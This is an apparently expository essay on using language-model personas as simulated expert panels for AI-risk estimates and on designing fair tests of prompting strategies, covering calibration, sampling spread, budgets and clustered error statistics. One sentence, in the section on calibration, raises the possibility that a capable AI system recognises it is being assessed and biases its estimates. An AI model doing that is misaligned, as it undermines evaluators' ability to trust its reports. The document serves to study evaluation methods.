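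### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared nine experts with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups estimated ten parts of one risk calculation at several levels of AI ability. In outline, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

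The personas' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the other quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The calculation multiplies these numbers, so the differences compound. If three of a model's estimates are half the experts', its total is an eighth of theirs. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

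The 6% figure is less impressive than it sounds because both groups started from the same baseline values. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI and the experts raise this to 66%, the unchanged baseline is only 9% below their estimate. Scoring the baseline values on all the questions would show how much the model's own judgement contributes.

The model's estimates were also inconsistent. The prompt stated that an AI system able to complete a hard task could complete all the easier ones too, so a harder task should never lead to a lower estimate. The model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, while the experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily. Murray and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been more consistent because they saw all the task descriptions together, which would resemble the advantage of joint prompting in the material ratings. Asking the model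 about every level of ability in one prompt would test this explanation.

The personas varied less than the experts, and the ranges they gave were less informative. The experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as they considered more capable AI systems, but the model's answers had no such pattern. A range that is too narrow can also distort the average. The study calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

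mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate has a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. A model that predicts no effect from AI might repeat the best guess of 10 but give a range of 5 to 15. The mean then falls to 10, so AI appears to reduce the harm by more than half. Murray and colleagues saw this effect in several of their nine risk calculations, although the model's written reasons sometimes did predict that AI tools would hinder an attacker.

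The experts' answers had flaws too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of ability. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 from expert to expert.

### What personas, feedback and repeated sampling contribute

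Lorenz and Fritz later put the December 2025 questions to their own panels, which allows a direct comparison of spread between people and models. But the two studies are not independent, because they use the same nine experts and Fritz is an author of both. In the table, a higher number means more disagreement within a panel.

| Panel | First round | Second round | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
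| Opus 4.1, five personas | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1, five personas | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The GPT-5.1 personas had about a seventh of the experts' spread in each round. Opus 4.1's spread was much closer to the experts' in the first round, but most of it disappeared in the second.

The choice of model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona played by the two different models differed by 4.8. By the end of the second round, feedback had reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4.

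In a separate test on the earlier questions, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The panel's average estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Using five identical personas amounts to sampling one prompt five times, so this is the closest either study comes to comparing personas with parallel sampling. The result suggests that specialist personas have little effect on the average, but the test does not show whether they increase the spread or make the estimates more accurate.

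Neither study measured how much the answers vary by chance. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe asking each persona once, at a temperature of 1.0. Some of the apparent difference of opinion between the compliance officer and AI researcher personas may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

The benefit of a second round is also doubtful. In the December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues tried one, but it did not noticeably improve the estimates, unlike in most human Delphi studies, so they used a single round. Lorenz and Fritz describe a case where feedback made the answers worse. The question was about the average size of a payment, and the briefing gave an average of $550,000 and a 30% chance of payment. The human experts worked from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000.

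The fifth Opus 4.1 persona read the question correctly and answered $575,000. The mediator then noted in its summary that one estimate was notably higher than the others, and the persona lowered its answer to $275,000. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and identified the likely confusion. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Giving the personas different job descriptions had not prevented a shared misreading, and rewording the question helped far more than discussion did.

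### Why models' answers are narrower

People on a panel differ in their training, jobs and experiences. Five personas on one model all draw on the same weights, and a few sentences about a career cannot supply the cases that a real specialist remembers. This may explain much of the difference in spread, but the way developers train models probably adds to it.

Grandi and colleagues suggested that a later stage of training, based on people's preferences between answers, might explain the near-constant material scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias. In the standard form of preference training, the ideal result is

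p_after ∝ p_before × exp(r / β)

where p is the probability of an answer, r is the reward learned from people's preferences, and β limits how far training can move the model. Suppose that people reward familiarity, so that r includes a bonus of α × log(p_before). If the answers are otherwise equally good, this gives

p_after ∝ p_before^(1 + α/β)

An exponent above 1 makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer. For example, if a model would rate a steel helmet 3, 5 or 8 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an exponent of 2 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. For a one-token score, this is the same as halving the temperature. Doubling the temperature would undo this in this simple case, but many current models don't offer that setting. Real preference training also changes much more than the familiarity of answers.

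Some evidence suggests that the preference stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and the later preference stage reduced it. After that stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, the sampled answers all had essentially the same meaning. Questions about facts should have consistent answers, however, so this alone doesn't establish that a model will understate disagreement about engineering. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data doesn't fix the problem, because a larger sample of biased choices measures the same bias more precisely.

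The same paper also found that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied text than the human text they are supposed to match. Using a base model, which has not had the later training, would not guarantee a realistic spread either. *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores* tested 17 models on predicting people's outcomes from survey data, and found that the base models consistently overestimated the uncertainty.

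### Asking for a distribution

If repeated answers are too similar, a researcher can ask the model to describe the range of answers instead. Zhang and colleagues call their version verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the procedure: the prompt requests several different responses with a probability for each, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For the helmet, the request could be:

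> Imagine that 100 engineers with experience of choosing materials rate steel for a lightweight sports helmet, from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (excellent). How many would give each score?

Researchers who compare models with opinion surveys use the term "distributional alignment" for how well a model's distribution of answers matches people's. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) measures the mismatch by total variation, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The average was 0.204 when GPT-4 stated a distribution and 0.237 when it wrote out a sequence of simulated answers. People who tried to guess the same distributions scored 0.250. GPT-4 did better than the people, but this is a low bar according to the paper, since people are known to predict their political opponents' opinions poorly.

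A researcher can also read the probability the model assigns to each answer token. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated than people's answers. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), token probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer, while a distribution the model states is closer to what it has learned about other people's answers. An engineer who wants to know whether colleagues would disagree should therefore ask a different question from one who wants a single rating.

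A model's stated distribution can match people's merely because both are wide. *Speak vs. Know* compared the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match because opinion there was spread almost evenly over the options. Only questions on which people agree would reveal that a model always states a wide distribution, as with the random rater in the helmet example.

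Leaving the random draw to software is also safer, since a model may describe a distribution correctly but fail to follow it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests prompts meant to correct this, including one that tells a model it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) concludes from simulated coin flips that better wording alone does not reliably fix the problem. Its alternative is to generate candidate flips and have the model accept or reject each one, which reduced the total error for Llama 3.1 70B from 19.8 to 6.1. That method needs a known target distribution, which researchers don't have when they are trying to find out how engineers would answer.

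### Low cost and uncertain calibration

Simulated panels cost so little that researchers can use them where a human panel would be infeasible. Lorenz and Fritz's five-question comparison with human panels cost $1.69 with GPT-5.1 and took five minutes. The longer set of December 2025 questions cost $10.94 with GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Opus 4.1. Researchers can therefore repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes. For example, when Lorenz and Fritz added recent ice-sheet observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have had to meet again, and its members' earlier answers might have influenced their new ones.

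*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this approach. Some participants were concerned that it was new and lacked validation, but there was also a strong desire to test it because few experts understand both AI and a particular risk. Murray, who led the December 2025 study, also co-wrote the workshop paper.

Calibration is the main unresolved problem that Jackson and colleagues identify. If a well-calibrated panel gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Estimates can be consistent and move in the right direction without meeting this standard. The catastrophes have not happened, so there are no outcomes to check the estimates against, and human estimates are a weak substitute when expert groups differ as much as Panels A and B did. Lorenz and Fritz's tests partly remedy this because they have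 known answers, but they involve filling gaps in a table of benchmark scores, which is much easier than predicting the damage from an AI system that does not yet exist.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that models' estimates inherit biases from their training data, and that using AI systems to judge the risks of AI is circular. A more capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust a model's estimate less than a human panel's, even if the two are equally accurate.

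The workshop paper recommends that further research prioritize comparing models over comparing prompts. Results from Lorenz and Fritz support this, since changing the model moved the estimates twice as far as changing the persona. They advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

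## Running a fair comparison: a worked design for the material ratings

The 144 material ratings are a good basis for a new test of the four strategies, because the experts' scores are public and current models can answer all the questions cheaply. The strategies in the 2024 study differed nineteenfold in running time, and each was tested with one wording and apparently one answer per question. A new test should correct these weaknesses and also include joint prompting, which had the lowest average error in 2024.

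### One model, fixed settings, mixed order

Every strategy should run on the same model version, from the same provider, with the same temperature and reasoning effort. The provider matters because companies can run the same model in different ways, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that such differences can materially change what a model can do. It advises evaluators to record the provider along with the other settings.

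A provider may also change a model during the test. Yang and Wang could not rule this out when Opus 5's results varied widely between runs. If a researcher ran all the zero-shot questions on Monday and all the chain-of-thought questions on Thursday, a change on Wednesday would look like an effect of the strategy. Sending the requests for all strategies in random order spreads the effect of any change evenly across them.

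*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the low temperature is itself the subject of study. In one of its examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At a temperature of zero the randomness disappears, but the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4 and the total is unchanged. Averaging repeated answers at the original temperature would bring the variance down towards 1/12.

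Reasoning models need separate treatment. On an open model that lets users switch reasoning off, such as Qwen3.6-27B, the researcher can compare a direct answer with written steps. On a model that always reasons, comparing effort settings is more useful. Testing one model of each kind would cover both cases.

The table gives the number of requests for one model, with five wordings and twenty runs of each.

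| Condition | What the researcher sends | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One material at a time | 14,400 |
| Few-shot | The same, after solved examples | 14,400 |
| Chain-of-thought | The same, asking for reasons and then a score in one reply | 14,400 |
| Joint | Nine materials at a time | 1,600 |
| Parallel sampling | Nothing new, since it combines the stored zero-shot answers | 0 |

Sending the chain-of-thought requests one after another would take about four days at GPT-4's speed in 2024. The researcher should first run a pilot on a few questions to catch errors before the full run.

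### Several wordings for each strategy

If each strategy is tested with only one wording, a researcher cannot tell whether a poor few-shot result comes from the strategy or from the wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models rate text using five versions of each prompt, written to mean the same thing, at a temperature close to zero. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt, but averaged 0.40 across the five versions. For open-ended ratings from 1 to 10, the task most like the material survey, agreement across versions was 0.28. Ten human annotators given the same versions reached 0.80. In some settings, rewording the prompt also changed which of two models ranked higher.

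These figures probably overstate the effect on MAE. The version of kappa that the researchers emphasise treats a change from 7 to 8 as equal to a change from 2 to 9. The prompts may not have been fully equivalent either, since people who compared them rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. An engineer rating materials might consider cost when asked "how suitable is steel?" but not when asked the similar question "how well would steel perform?" The wordings should therefore differ in layout, order and tone but keep the same criterion.

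Chance variation can look like an effect of wording. When Subasic and colleagues kept the prompt unchanged and raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39, about as low as when they reworded the prompt. At ordinary temperatures, a test that ran each wording once could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid answer matching, which marks correct answers wrong for unexpected phrasing. The variation shrank substantially when a language model graded the answers instead. Similarly, a program that accepts only a bare number would reject "8/10" or "Score: 8", making prompts that encourage such replies look worse than they are.

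An average over many questions can hide large effects of wording on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o 198 hard science questions 100 times each, beginning the prompt with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". On one question the model was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please", and on another 63 points more often with "I order". These were the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but differences that large over 100 answers are far too large to be explained by chance. Across all the questions, the differences nearly cancelled, leaving no significant difference overall.

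A change of wording might therefore leave the MAE unchanged but move steel above aluminium in the ratings for the helmet and below it for the spatula handle. Every strategy should use the same five versions of the basic question, so that the researcher can compare zero-shot and few-shot prompting within each version.

### Tuning and examples from other designs

A researcher who tries ten prompts on the 144 questions and reports only the best result will make that prompt look better than it is. Suppose ten wordings are equally good and chance moves the measured MAE of each by about 0.15, independently of the others. The lowest of the ten will then be about 0.23 below the true value on average, which is more than the 0.138 difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompting in 2024. A strategy given ten attempts would therefore score better than an equally good one given a single attempt.

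The remedy is to tune on other questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests setting aside two to five items for free experiment and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Here, this split would leave about four of the sixteen designs for the test, which would make the uncertainty at least twice as large as with all sixteen.

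It would be better to keep all sixteen designs for the test and collect ratings for twelve new ones. If 20 engineers each rated nine materials for all twelve, each would set 108 sliders, fewer than in the original survey. The average of 20 scores would have a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is precise enough for choosing prompts. Two of the new designs could be used for free experimentation, four for few-shot examples and six for tuning.

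Each strategy should then receive the same amount of tuning, for example ten candidate prompts and the same number of trial answers per prompt. This is only roughly fair, because few-shot prompting has more to adjust than zero-shot prompting, including the number, choice and order of the examples, so ten attempts cover less of its range of options. Parallel sampling mainly requires a choice between the mean, the median and a vote. Publishing the results of every attempt would show whether a strategy was still improving when tuning stopped.

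The few-shot examples in 2024 came from outside the sixteen designs, so they did not reveal any answers, but Grandi and colleagues wrote the scores themselves. In the new test, the examples should use the median scores of the 20 engineers. The researcher should use several sets of examples, because the choice of set changed the bias in the sketch ratings by up to half a point. In one additional set, the researcher should shuffle the scores among the materials to test whether the model copies only the general level of the scores.

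### Possible training on the public data

To check whether a newer model was trained on the experts' scores, the researcher can start by asking it for the survey's averages from memory, as Lorenz and Fritz did with benchmark results. If it can't recite them, that is some evidence that it wasn't trained on them, but not proof, because training can influence a model's answers without enabling it to reproduce the source.

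Nobody has published ratings for the new designs, so they allow a second check for memorisation. The researcher could run a current model and Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights predate the public data, on the sixteen old designs and the six new ones used for tuning. The prompts would have to be untuned, because the tuned ones were fitted to the new designs. If the current model's lead over Mixtral were much larger on the old designs than on the new ones, memorisation would be a likely reason. But with so few new designs, the check would probably miss an effect smaller than about half a point.

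Memorisation could also favour one strategy over another. A model that had memorised the survey data might reproduce it more easily from the original zero-shot prompt, which repeats the survey's question, than from a list of nine materials or a prompt that begins with examples. Comparing the original wording with the other four wordings would show whether the original has an unusual advantage.

### Matching budgets

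GPT-4's chain-of-thought run took 19 times as long as its zero-shot run, so a fair test compares one chain-of-thought answer with a combination of about 19 zero-shot answers. In the 2024 data, this would not help chain-of-thought prompting, which already had a higher MAE than a single zero-shot answer. Matching computation matters more when the slower strategy performs better, because using the extra computation in another way might have produced the same improvement.

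The ratio of 19 applies only to running time. The next table shows other measures of resource use, assuming a question of 90 tokens, reasoning of 400 tokens, and output tokens that cost five times as much as input tokens. Only the first and third rows come from the 2024 study.

| Unit of cost | One chain-of-thought answer in two steps costs as much as |
|---|---|
| Requests | 2 zero-shot answers |
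| All tokens | about 10 |
| Running time | 19 |
| Price | about 27 |
| Output tokens | about 400 |

Running time depends on how busy the provider is, and counting only output tokens leaves out the cost of sending the question again. Price is the most useful unit for an engineer paying for the answers. The researcher can avoid depending on one choice by plotting the error for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 combined zero-shot answers and marking the chain-of-thought result on the plot. The joint prompt belongs there too. GPT-4 could have answered it five times, with the materials in a different order each time, in the time that one zero-shot pass took.

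*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens in total. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five hard benchmarks, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. The study found that which approach works better can depend on the total number of tokens.

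| Benchmark | Solved by one long attempt | Solved by ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
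| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

The percentages are for the largest budget tested, and for HealthBench a "solved" task is one with a score above the median. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt would do better than ten short ones with 100,000 tokens, but worse with a million. An evaluator who tested only one budget would therefore recommend the wrong method for the other. Newer models also tended to gain less from extra attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the researchers used only twelve problems from it.

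Ten attempts would lose part of their advantage on material ratings. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when something can identify the successful one, such as a test that runs a program, but nobody can pick out the right rating of steel. A program that drew ten scores at random would include one within a point of an expert's 4 about 96% of the time, but this would be no use to an engineer. A fair comparison should therefore score parallel sampling only on the mean, median or vote it delivers.

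### Repeated runs and failed answers

Twenty runs of each wording give 100 zero-shot answers per question, enough for five separate groups of 19. They also let the researcher measure the spread across repeated runs.

With an open model, zero-shot and few-shot prompts don't need sampling if the score is the first thing the model writes. The researcher can read the probability of each score directly and calculate the average, as Miller recommends. Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so the calculation must separate a score of 1 from the start of a 10. Chain-of-thought prompts still need sampling, because the score depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

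All strategies need the same rule for unusable answers. In the 2025 repetition, only the search agent received reruns, and the researchers dropped any answers that were still unusable. A fairer rule would accept any reply that contains one clear final score, including "8/10", and allow every strategy one retry. The researcher should then report the failure rate and calculate the MAE twice, once on the questions that every strategy answered and once with a score of 5 in place of each missing answer.

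Even a few missing answers can matter. Suppose a strategy has an MAE of 3.0 on the 95% of questions it answers. Its overall MAE would be 2.95 if its MAE on the remaining 5% were 2, and 3.2 if it were 7. This range of 0.25 is wider than the gap between zero-shot and few-shot prompting in 2024.

### Baselines and separate measures

A random baseline shows how bad an MAE can be. If a program picks each score from 0 to 10 with equal probability, its average distance from an expert's score e is

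((e − 5)² + 30) / 11

The experts' scores in 2024 had a standard deviation of 3.35, so a program that picks a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would have an expected mean absolute error (MAE) of at least (3.35² + 30) / 11, or about 3.7. A program that always answers 5 would have an MAE of roughly 2.9. GPT-4's MAE with chain-of-thought prompting was 3.48, which is closer to the random program's. Any new test should report both programs' MAEs beside the models'.

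A third program gives each material a fixed score, whatever the design. Its score for titanium in the helmet, for example, should be the experts' median for titanium over the other fifteen designs, because including the helmet ratings would give it an unfair advantage. If a strategy can't beat this program on MAE, its result doesn't show that it makes good use of the design.

For the expert baseline, the researcher can randomly split the experts on each question into two halves and score both the first half and the model against the second. The researcher should compare a single model answer with a single expert from the first half, and a combination of 19 answers with the median of the whole first half, since averaging helps people as well as models. Repeating the split many times keeps the result from depending on one random division.

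Baselines should be scored by the same rule as the models. Meincke and colleagues counted a science question as passed only if GPT-4o answered it correctly in all 100 attempts, and found that the model did not significantly beat random guessing, which they set at 25%. A program that guessed afresh on each attempt would almost never be right all 100 times, so it would pass close to 0% of the questions. The 25% baseline fits a program that guesses once per question and then repeats that answer. GPT-4o passed about 30%, which is only slightly better than repeating one guess but far better than guessing afresh each time.

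The results should keep four things separate:

- **Bias** should appear for each material as well as overall, so that a high score for steel cannot cancel a low one for glass.
- **Error** is the MAE, reported beside the error floor.
- **Ranking** is the rank correlation over the nine materials within each design, averaged over the sixteen designs. A second correlation, over the sixteen designs for each material, would show whether the model knows where titanium is worth using.
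- **Spread** needs two figures, the standard deviation across repeated runs and the Wasserstein distance between the model's scores and the experts'.

### How uncertain the differences are

All the strategies use the same 144 questions, so the researcher should compare the strategies question by question. For each question, let d be the strategy's MAE minus the zero-shot MAE. Some questions have high errors under every strategy because the experts disagree about them, and the subtraction removes much of that shared error.

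The 144 differences are not independent. A strategy that misunderstands the underwater component will probably misjudge several materials for it, so the questions about one design form a cluster. If s is the standard deviation of d, n the number of questions, m the number in each cluster and ρ the correlation within a cluster, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = (s / √n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

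This is the clustered standard error that Miller recommends, in the special case where all clusters have the same size and the same correlation. His general formula estimates the correlation from the data. On three language benchmarks with related questions, it gave standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones.

For the material ratings, n is 144 and m is 9. The values of s and ρ are unknown, so assume that s is 1.0 and ρ is 0.2. Then

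SE = (1.0 / 12) × √(1 + 8 × 0.2) = 0.083 × 1.61 = 0.134

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.134, or about 0.26, on either side of the measured difference.

| GPT-4, 2024, compared with zero-shot | Change in MAE | 95% interval under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompting | −0.038 | −0.30 to +0.23 |
| Few-shot | +0.172 | −0.09 to +0.44 |
| Chain-of-thought | +0.528 | +0.26 to +0.79 |

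The loss from chain-of-thought prompting is distinguishable from zero, but the gain from joint prompting and the loss from few-shot prompting are not. This doesn't prove that joint and zero-shot prompting are equally good. Showing that would require an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

The assumptions matter, so the next table gives the half-width of the interval for other values.

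| Standard deviation of d | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The joint gain of 0.038 is too small to detect in every cell. The chain-of-thought loss is clear if the standard deviation is 1.0 but doubtful if it is 2.0. Grandi and colleagues published the models' answers and their code along with the survey, so a researcher could calculate both values without sending new requests.

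The researcher can average the nine differences in each design, which leaves sixteen numbers, and divide their standard deviation by √16, or 4. This gives almost exactly the same result as Miller's formula. With only sixteen numbers, the multiplier should be 2.13 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval in the example from 0.26 to 0.29.

Sixteen also overstates the number of independent designs, because the four helmet designs are related, as are the four that require low weight. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two conditions with mixed-effects models, which estimate how much variation comes from each kind of grouping. Such a model could include separate terms for product and requirement, but four of each is too few to estimate them well. The researchers also chose the designs to produce contrasting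 ratings, so the interval applies to similar designs, not to engineering in general.

More runs would not narrow the interval much. Suppose half of the question-specific variance of d comes from chance differences between runs. Averaging the errors of ten runs would then reduce the half-width only from 0.26 to 0.24, because the variation between designs remains. An 80% chance of confirming a gain of 0.038 would require about 1,600 designs, so the gain is probably too small to be worth pursuing.

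Repeated answers can also make a result look far more certain than it is. If an analyst treated 100 answers to each of the 144 questions as 14,400 independent observations, with the same standard deviation, the half-width would shrink to 0.016 and the joint gain of 0.038 would appear firmly established. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole clusters, which keeps all the answers to a question together.

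The interval should also account for variation in prompt wording. Suppose the difference between two strategies varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2. The half-width is then 0.47 with one wording, as in 2024, and 0.32 with five. Under these assumptions, if the finding that chain-of-thought prompting hurt GPT-4 is meant to apply beyond one particular prompt, its interval would still exclude zero, but only narrowly.

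### Fixing the plan in advance

Four comparisons with zero-shot prompting, each made on five measures for two models, give 40 results. If no strategy made any difference, about two would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher could report those two and leave out the rest, or choose between the mean and the median after seeing which looked better. A statistical correction helps only if it covers every comparison made, so *evalci* applies its corrections to all pairs of models.

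Two published procedures address these problems in different ways. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the UK institute uses to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. Researchers should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, keep test data out of the tuning, fix egregious failures and try all the prompting techniques that might help. The institute worries mainly about underestimating dangerous abilities, and says good elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation. Its researchers also share negative results, partly so that colleagues do not repeat failed attempts.

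In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues worry more about selective reporting. They adapt preregistration from medicine and psychology, where researchers deposit their plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting data. Their procedure has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase and completes the registration at the end of the sixth, explaining every departure so that readers can see what changed. The plan can stay private or go only to selected reviewers.

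| | UK elicitation protocol | PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Main error to prevent | Underestimating a model | Reporting only favourable results |
| Attitude to changing prompts | Keep improving them | Record and explain changes to the plan |
| Intended users | The institute's own research teams | Developers, outside evaluators and regulators, especially smaller teams |
| Record | Shared internal reports | Time-stamped plan and final report |

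The two fit together if the researcher registers twice. The first registration would set out the tuning allowance, the scoring rules and the main comparison. The second, after tuning, would fix the exact prompts, and the researcher would open the 144 questions only after that. PREP-Eval allows this, since it permits several passes through the early phases. The UK checklist would guide the work between the two registrations, with the one change that the researcher must try equally hard for every strategy, even one that nobody expects to win.

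Preregistration is weaker here than in a medical trial, where researchers register before the data exist. Anyone can download the experts' ratings, try a hundred prompts, and then register the best one as a plan. A convincing test would therefore repeat the main comparison on a few designs whose ratings an independent group keeps private until the prompts are fixed.

### Best prompts or typical prompts

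The tuned prompts and the ordinary ones answer different questions, and they can favour different strategies. Suppose that five wordings of each strategy have these MAEs, which are invented for illustration:

| Strategy | Five wordings | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.8, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Few-shot | 2.5, 3.0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

A company building a material-selection tool can test its prompt before release and then use the same one for every customer, so it should compare each method's best wording and choose few-shot prompting. An engineer who types a new question each day has no expert ratings to test it against and may end up with any of the five wordings. Zero-shot prompting is better for that engineer, and its worst wording is also much less harmful.

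For the first comparison, the researcher should take the prompts that performed best on the tuning designs and report their results on the sixteen test designs. For the second, the prompts should come from people who would use the model. Twenty engineers could write down how they would ask about steel for a helmet, without seeing any results, and the researcher could test a random selection of their questions. Subasic and colleagues had a language model write their alternative wordings, which is quicker but may miss real differences in how engineers ask, such as leaving out the scale or adding a budget.

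The AI Security Institute also considers users of different skill, because malicious users vary in how well they write prompts and judge the answers. Ordinary engineers vary in the same way. A polymer specialist may notice that a model has overrated an elastomer grip and ask again with better examples, while a student may accept the first number. Reporting each strategy's average, best and worst results across wordings would let both find the figure that applies to their use.
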